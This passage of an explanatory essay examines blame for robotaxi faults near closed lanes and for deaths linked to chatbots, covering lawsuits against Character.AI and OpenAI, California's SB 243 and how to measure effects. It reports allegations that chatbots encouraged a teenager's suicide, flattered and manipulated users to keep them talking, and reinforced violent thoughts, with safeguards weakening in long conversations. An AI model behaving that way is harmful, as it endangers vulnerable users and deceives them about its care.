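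Koopman's opponents have a point about fairness, because a company can't prevent every crash that others cause. Koopman accepts that a count of at-fault crashes could be useful if independent reviewers assigned the blame, and he suggests publishing it alongside the total. If at-fault crashes fell but total injuries did not, blame might only be shifting from robotaxis to human drivers.

The objection does little to weaken Waymo's own comparisons, which have counted crashes regardless of fault. It applies more to the insurance figures that Stossel cited, because insurers usually decide whether to pay a liability claim based on who was to blame.

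Deaths are too rare to show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Koopman calculated Waymo's share of deaths over its first roughly 100 million miles by dividing each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. One death in a three-vehicle crash counted as 0.33 and another in a seven-vehicle crash as 0.14, for a total of 0.47. He considered this roughly comparable to a human driver's 0.63 to 0.7. But 0.63 is the probability that a driver who averages one fatal crash per 100 million miles will have at least one over that distance, and the expected number is 1. One of his readers made a better comparison, with the American average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. The reader guessed that a driver who was never at fault would still have about half that rate, which would put Waymo closer to a perfect driver than to an average one. Koopman himself says that two crashes are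 weak evidence either way.

### A safe fleet with a dangerous fault

Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be unfit to drive near closed lanes. The average crash rate is:

average = w × c + (1 − w) × d

Here w is the share of miles driven near closed lanes, c is the crash rate there, and d is the crash rate everywhere else. If w is very small, c can be very high without changing the average crash rate much.

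Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance, spread evenly, and Waymo's cars would normally have 18. Suppose also that one mile in a thousand is near a closed lane, where Waymo's cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers. Human drivers would have 0.1 crashes on those miles and Waymo's cars would have 1. Waymo's total would rise from 18 to about 19, so it would still have 81% fewer crashes than human drivers, down from 82%. Nobody could tell from that overall figure that people working behind the cones faced ten times the risk that human drivers pose.

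Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents, which is some reassurance, but eleven incidents are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each incursion had a 24% chance of injuring someone, and the chances were independent, there would still be a 5% probability that none of the eleven caused an injury. The real risk may be far lower. To estimate it, the DMV would need to know how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly, how fast they were going when they entered the others, and how close they came to workers. It would also need figures for human drivers, who sometimes drive into closed lanes and kill people there.

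### What each view would have advised in November

Robinson's supporters would want to know what the public thought Waymo deserved, and they can't learn that from a widely shared clip. They could still argue that most people judge carelessness more severely after a warning, and Waymo had known of the problem since April. This might justify a fine, though a modest one because nobody was hurt. The argument is little help in deciding when the cars should return to freeways, since keeping them off is meant to prevent harm, not to punish Waymo.

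Officials who treat blame as evidence would investigate the complaints. Slade's account of helplessness fits what Killoran and Park call diminished control, so the DMV might ask how quickly a passenger or a remote worker can stop a car that has entered a closed lane. Officials would also ask Waymo to report incidents nobody had filmed. If an earlier assembly had decided how many failures after a repair should lead to a restriction, they could apply its rule.

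Supporters of regulating by measured harm would oppose taking the cars off city streets, where they have the best record. They would probably accept a short restriction on freeways, because the fault had come back and a car at freeway speed could kill several workers. But they might ask for a narrower order, since California publishes planned lane closures and Waymo could have avoided only those stretches. A narrower order would not have protected workers at emergency closures or helped with the patrol cars on Interstate 280, which is a good reason for the broader order until Waymo has a remedy.

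People who want only humans and companies held responsible would welcome the DMV's action against Waymo's permits. They would want to know who approved the return to freeways in July and what tests the new software had passed. They would also notice that Slade told reporters "The Waymo started freaking out", whereas NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. The report's description makes it easier to trace the failure to the engineers who set those priorities, but Slade's wording did not stop regulators from holding the company to account.

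Altehenger and Menges could defend passengers who blamed the car, since refusing to ride in it and protesting about it might both do some good. But the car was not much like Tesber. Its failure to recognise a construction zone is closer to the triage system's mistake, and even its mistaken priorities were meant to avoid other dangers.

### Did the suspensions save lives?

The restriction on Waymo prevents any harm its cars would have done on freeways, but people still have to travel. Some passengers will take a Waymo on city streets, some will travel with a human driver, and others will stay at home. The direct effect is:

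extra harm = harm on the replacement trips − harm Waymo's cars would have done on freeways

Suppose Waymo's cars had been driving a million freeway miles a week. After the restriction, Waymo's cars drive 600,000 of those miles on city streets instead, where they have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers take over another 300,000 on freeways, where they have 1.5 per million. The remaining 100,000 miles are not driven. The replacement driving leads to 0.87 injury crashes a week. If Waymo's cars would have had 0.4 injury crashes a week on freeways, not counting those caused by the fault with closed lanes, the restriction adds 0.47 a week.

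About two incidents a week occurred in closed lanes between the start of October and 9 November. At these invented crash rates, roughly one in four of those incidents would have had to injure someone for the restriction to prevent more injury crashes than it caused. But a freeway collision with a worker on foot is much more likely to be fatal than an ordinary injury crash, so the restriction could save lives even if far fewer than one in four incidents injured someone.

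Deaths are too rare to test this. Such a fleet would cover eight million freeway miles in two months, and human drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance at the American average of 1.26 per 100 million miles. Researchers would have to count injuries, near misses and closed lanes that the cars handled correctly. They would also need trip records showing how passengers travelled instead.

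Waymo has paused its freeway service nationwide, which makes the comparison harder because no city still has the service. Researchers could compare the five areas that lost it with Waymo's other cities, which never had it. If Waymo restores freeway rides one area at a time, researchers could also compare areas that have the service again with areas that do not yet have it.

The indirect effects may matter more. If the restriction makes Waymo find a lasting remedy sooner, it could protect workers for years. But if it puts people off robotaxis altogether, it could lead to more deaths, as in the earlier calculation about delay. The main benefit of suspending Cruise may have been that other companies saw the consequences of leaving something out. Researchers could check this by comparing companies' crash reports with police records and video from before and after October 2023. If the later reports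 leave out fewer important facts, the suspension made it easier for regulators to find dangerous faults, including faults in other companies' cars.

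## Chatbots linked to deaths: lawsuits, public anger and new rules

People have more reason to think of a chatbot as a person than a driverless car, because chatbots write as "I", remember what users have told them and express sympathy. If human-like design draws blame away from companies, the effect should be easiest to find after deaths linked to chatbots. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that NPR had counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users before another 30 were filed on a single day in September 2026.

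### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app where people chat with characters, most of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had long and intimate conversations on the app with a chatbot modelled on a "Game of Thrones" character, and died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his own life.

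Garcia's claims included strict product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its defective product causes, even if the company was careful. She also alleged negligence, or a lack of reasonable care, and failure to warn. She said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.

The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech includes users' right to receive what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. This objection is strong when the alleged defect is that a chatbot agrees with everything,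 because that complaint is about its words. It is much weaker for age checks, which a court can assess without reading the conversations.

At that stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused Setzer's death. No court will now decide that in his case, because all the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

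In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Anyone with an unpaid claim against it must now compete with its other creditors, so it mattered that Garcia had also sued Google. Judge Conway had let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of one of the app's components, the underlying language model.

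### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's "confidant and therapist" and gave him practical help with his plans. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their argument that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

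OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said Raine had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it and that people he turned to had ignored him. The company also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint quoted the chats selectively.

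Futurism quotes a passage in which OpenAI also blames the user, attributing any harm to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, answered that Raine had used the chatbot the way OpenAI had programmed it to work. A jury that partly accepted OpenAI's argument could reduce the damages.

Both sides could be right about the transcripts. A chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line 100 times and make matters worse in its other replies. A jury would need to see the whole record, and would still have to decide what would probably have happened without ChatGPT.

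Other families make similar claims. Seven lawsuits in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). At the start of December, the families still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

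### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The company did not alert the police about the first account, for which Altman later apologised.

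OpenAI admits that it banned the user, that the user had a second account, and that it did not alert the police. The parties dispute how it made that last decision. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team wanted to tell the police but that executives concerned with public relations overruled the team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that the executive the plaintiffs name had no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it.

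The plaintiffs' main claims are that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting her and that GPT-4o was a defective product, because OpenAI had built it to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts instead of challenging them (Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). The negligence claim concerns a decision by people at the company who had seen a warning, so it doesn't depend on what kind of thing a chatbot is. But the plaintiffs must still show that a report to the police eight months before the attack would probably have prevented it.

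In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia because they involved the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*), and the province is now suing OpenAI too.

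On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats with ChatGPT be released five days later, except those about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried to keep the chats secret. The judge said "a central issue" was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

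### Whom people blamed

All the defendants in these cases are companies or people. Goldman points out that Garcia did not sue the chatbot. The choice of defendants is weak evidence against blame displacement, because American courts don't treat software as a legal person and lawyers look for defendants who can pay.

Plaintiffs use the chatbots' human-like manner as evidence against the companies. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI had no good grounds for claiming its products were safe. They also cite its models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as signs that the company was manipulating users to keep them talking.

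Relatives can also say that a chatbot played a leading part in a death and still sue the company that made it. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT "made him to believe" that someone of his character would suffer. The family is suing OpenAI. This fits the experiments in which people blamed an AI system more without blaming its company less.

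People who have no lawsuit to file may react differently. Kimura's working paper on reactions to Tumbler Ridge examines how public discussion reduces several distinct failures to one, blaming the language model as if it were a person. The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't show how common such blame is or whether people who express it are less critical of OpenAI.

Companies that have tried to shift responsibility have pointed to people and institutions. OpenAI blamed Raine's use of its product. Its request to move the Tumbler Ridge cases concerns which court should hear them, but it also draws attention to others' failures. Disclaimers can shift responsibility too. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that when Character.AI reminds users that its characters aren't real people, it puts the burden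 on users and leaves the design unchanged. A disclaimer may still help some users, but it becomes an excuse when the company knows that people grow dependent anyway and changes nothing else.

So far, the user seems a more likely scapegoat than the chatbot. California's law against blaming an AI system's autonomy doesn't stop a company from arguing that the user misused its product.

### Novels, video games and chatbots

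Philosophers at Oxford defend holding the companies responsible in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026). They treat talking to a chatbot as a way of engaging with a fictional character, and compare chatbots with novels and video games. The comparison covers how much control creators have, what the fictional world is like, what kind of engagement it encourages and how the experience is structured. Their argument is roughly this:

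1. Companies keep some control over a chatbot after releasing it.
2. They can also monitor how people use it.
3. Someone with that much control and access to information is morally responsible when use of the chatbot leads to harm, even without perfect control over what it writes.
4. AI companies are therefore morally responsible for such harm.

The title alludes to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people blamed for imitative suicides in the eighteenth century. Goethe could not see who was reading his book or change the ending for a reader in distress, but OpenAI can do something close to both. This is a good answer to Matthias's responsibility gap, because a company that can't predict a conversation may still be able to notice it and intervene.

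The argument fits Tumbler Ridge best, because OpenAI had noticed. It is weaker where a company has less control, for instance over a model that people download and run on their own computers. The third premise also needs a limit, because if a company watches for signs of crisis and responds well but a user dies anyway, it may have to explain what it did without deserving blame. Monitoring also has a drawback, since people may confide in a chatbot because they think nobody is reading.

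Maeda and Stark (2025), in *Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance*, spread responsibility more widely, arguing that many people, including developers, designers and users, together "animate" a chatbot, and that culture and institutions contribute too. They conclude that governing its human-like features must involve all these parties. In Character.AI's case, for example, Google's researchers built the original model, Character.AI designed the app, users wrote the characters, and television had made some of those characters famous.

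Users can help create a chatbot's character without controlling it. A teenager who names a chatbot can't add an age check or end a conversation for every other user. A company's lawyers might welcome Maeda and Stark's account because it gives users a part in creating the illusion, but Maeda and Stark regard unequal power as an obstacle to good governance. Their argument is most useful for deciding who must change something, such as app stores that set age ratings. The Oxford argument is better for deciding who should answer for a death.

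### How grief became policy

Parents took their case to legislators as well as courts. Megan Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee in September 2025 how chatbot companies designed their products to hold children's attention. That month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered several companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions.

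In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that Garcia had publicly supported. It took effect in January 2026. New York law already required crisis referrals and regular reminders that a companion chatbot is not human.

The FTC went further in 2026 by subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reported that the agency then demanded testimony. The probe covers more than chatbot deaths, so public anger over them may have been only one reason for it.

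Companies changed their products while the lawsuits were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name someone to alert if they seem to need support. It also announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats. The timing suggests the lawsuits and their publicity influenced these changes, though new laws were also on the way.

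### Which rules address a suspected cause?

Most of these measures respond to something that may have contributed to a death:

| Measure | Suspected cause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243: a procedure for suicidal users, with referral to crisis services | Missing crisis referral | OpenAI says Raine received more than 100 referrals |
| SB 243: a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, for known minors | Long conversations | Users can ignore it, and shorter sessions never trigger it |
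| SB 243: a notice that the chatbot is AI, where a reasonable person might be misled | Claims to be human | People can depend on something they know is software |
| SB 243: measures against sexually explicit material, for known minors | Sexualised conversations | The company may not know a user's age |
| OpenAI: parental controls and alerts | Parents unaware of a crisis | Parents have to set them up |
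| OpenAI: tests of long conversations | Safeguards that weaken over time | The company tests its own product |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s | Teenagers' dependence on characters | Teenagers can lie about their age or use another app |

The measures on long conversations are among the best supported, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. But reminding users after three hours treats this as a problem with their habits. Rules could address the product instead by requiring safeguards to work as well in the thousandth message as in the first.

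SB 243 also requires companies to state that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. This requirement mainly expresses disapproval, since the warning doesn't identify which children are at risk or make the company change anything. State laws declaring that AI is not a person are similar, and would not have changed any of these conversations. Disapproval has some value if it shows grieving families that others take their loss seriously, but legislators shouldn't count it as protection.

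A stronger provision of SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A family could therefore sue over a missing crisis procedure without first persuading a court that a chatbot is a product.

### People who might lose by the rules

Goldman worries that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to those who need them. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 3% said it had stopped them from having suicidal thoughts. The students chose to take part and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the app prevented deaths. Still, the students' answers indicate that a ban might take away something some vulnerable people value.

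Lawsuits can't show how many lives a chatbot saves. JURIST cites OpenAI's figure that about 1.2 million people a week discussed suicide with ChatGPT in late 2025. Suppose that in a group of that size, one in a thousand people, or 1,200, would die by suicide within a year if ChatGPT didn't exist. If good replies prevented 100 of those deaths and bad replies caused 50 others, ChatGPT would have saved a net 50 lives. Courts would hear from the 50 families it had harmed, and perhaps from some families of the 1,100 people who would have died anyway. The 100 survivors would have no reason to sue. Courts would hear much the same kinds of cases if ChatGPT had instead prevented 50 deaths and caused 100.

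The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. A chatbot can refer someone to a crisis service and keep talking, but excluding everyone under 18 cuts off teenagers who benefit. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, because he feared it could amount to a ban for minors. A company that fears a lawsuit might also do more than the law requires and end every conversation that mentions suicide, leaving a user who has nobody else to talk to with only a phone number.

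A duty to report threats raises a similar problem. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, wants the law to require such reports. Suppose a company flags 5,000 accounts a year for violent planning, and five of the users later attack someone. If the company had to report every account, the police would receive 1,000 reports for each attacker and might visit many people who had only written fiction or vented their anger. A duty limited to threats that trained reviewers consider credible would produce far fewer reports. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI's reviewers had considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat.

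### What data would show an effect

Nobody has yet shown that these rules reduce or increase deaths. OpenAI reports "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls, but this is only evidence that families use the controls, not that the controls make anyone safer. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that chatbots had become better at detecting distress or that more of their users were in distress.

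Death rates alone are not enough to tell whether a chatbot law prevents suicides. Suppose a state has two million teenagers, of whom about 200 die by suicide each year. Even if the underlying risk never changed, the totals for two successive years would differ by more than 20 nearly a third of the time. If chatbots contributed to four of the deaths and a new law prevented all four, the drop would be too small to distinguish from this normal variation.

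Researchers need to measure outcomes that are more common than deaths and more directly tied to the conversations. A company could randomly assign users to get a break reminder after one hour or after three, while giving crisis referrals to everyone. Independent researchers could then compare how often the two groups later showed signs of crisis and, for users who consented, how often they needed emergency care. To assess the ban on open-ended chats for minors, researchers would have to follow the teenagers who lost access, including those who moved to another app, and compare them with similar teenagers who kept it.

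The Tumbler Ridge chats offer a way to study blame outside the laboratory. After their release, researchers could classify public comments by whether they blame ChatGPT, OpenAI or both, and ask the commenters whether they want OpenAI to pay damages. If those who blame ChatGPT are less likely to want damages than others who are equally angry, the chatbot's human-like manner may be protecting the company.
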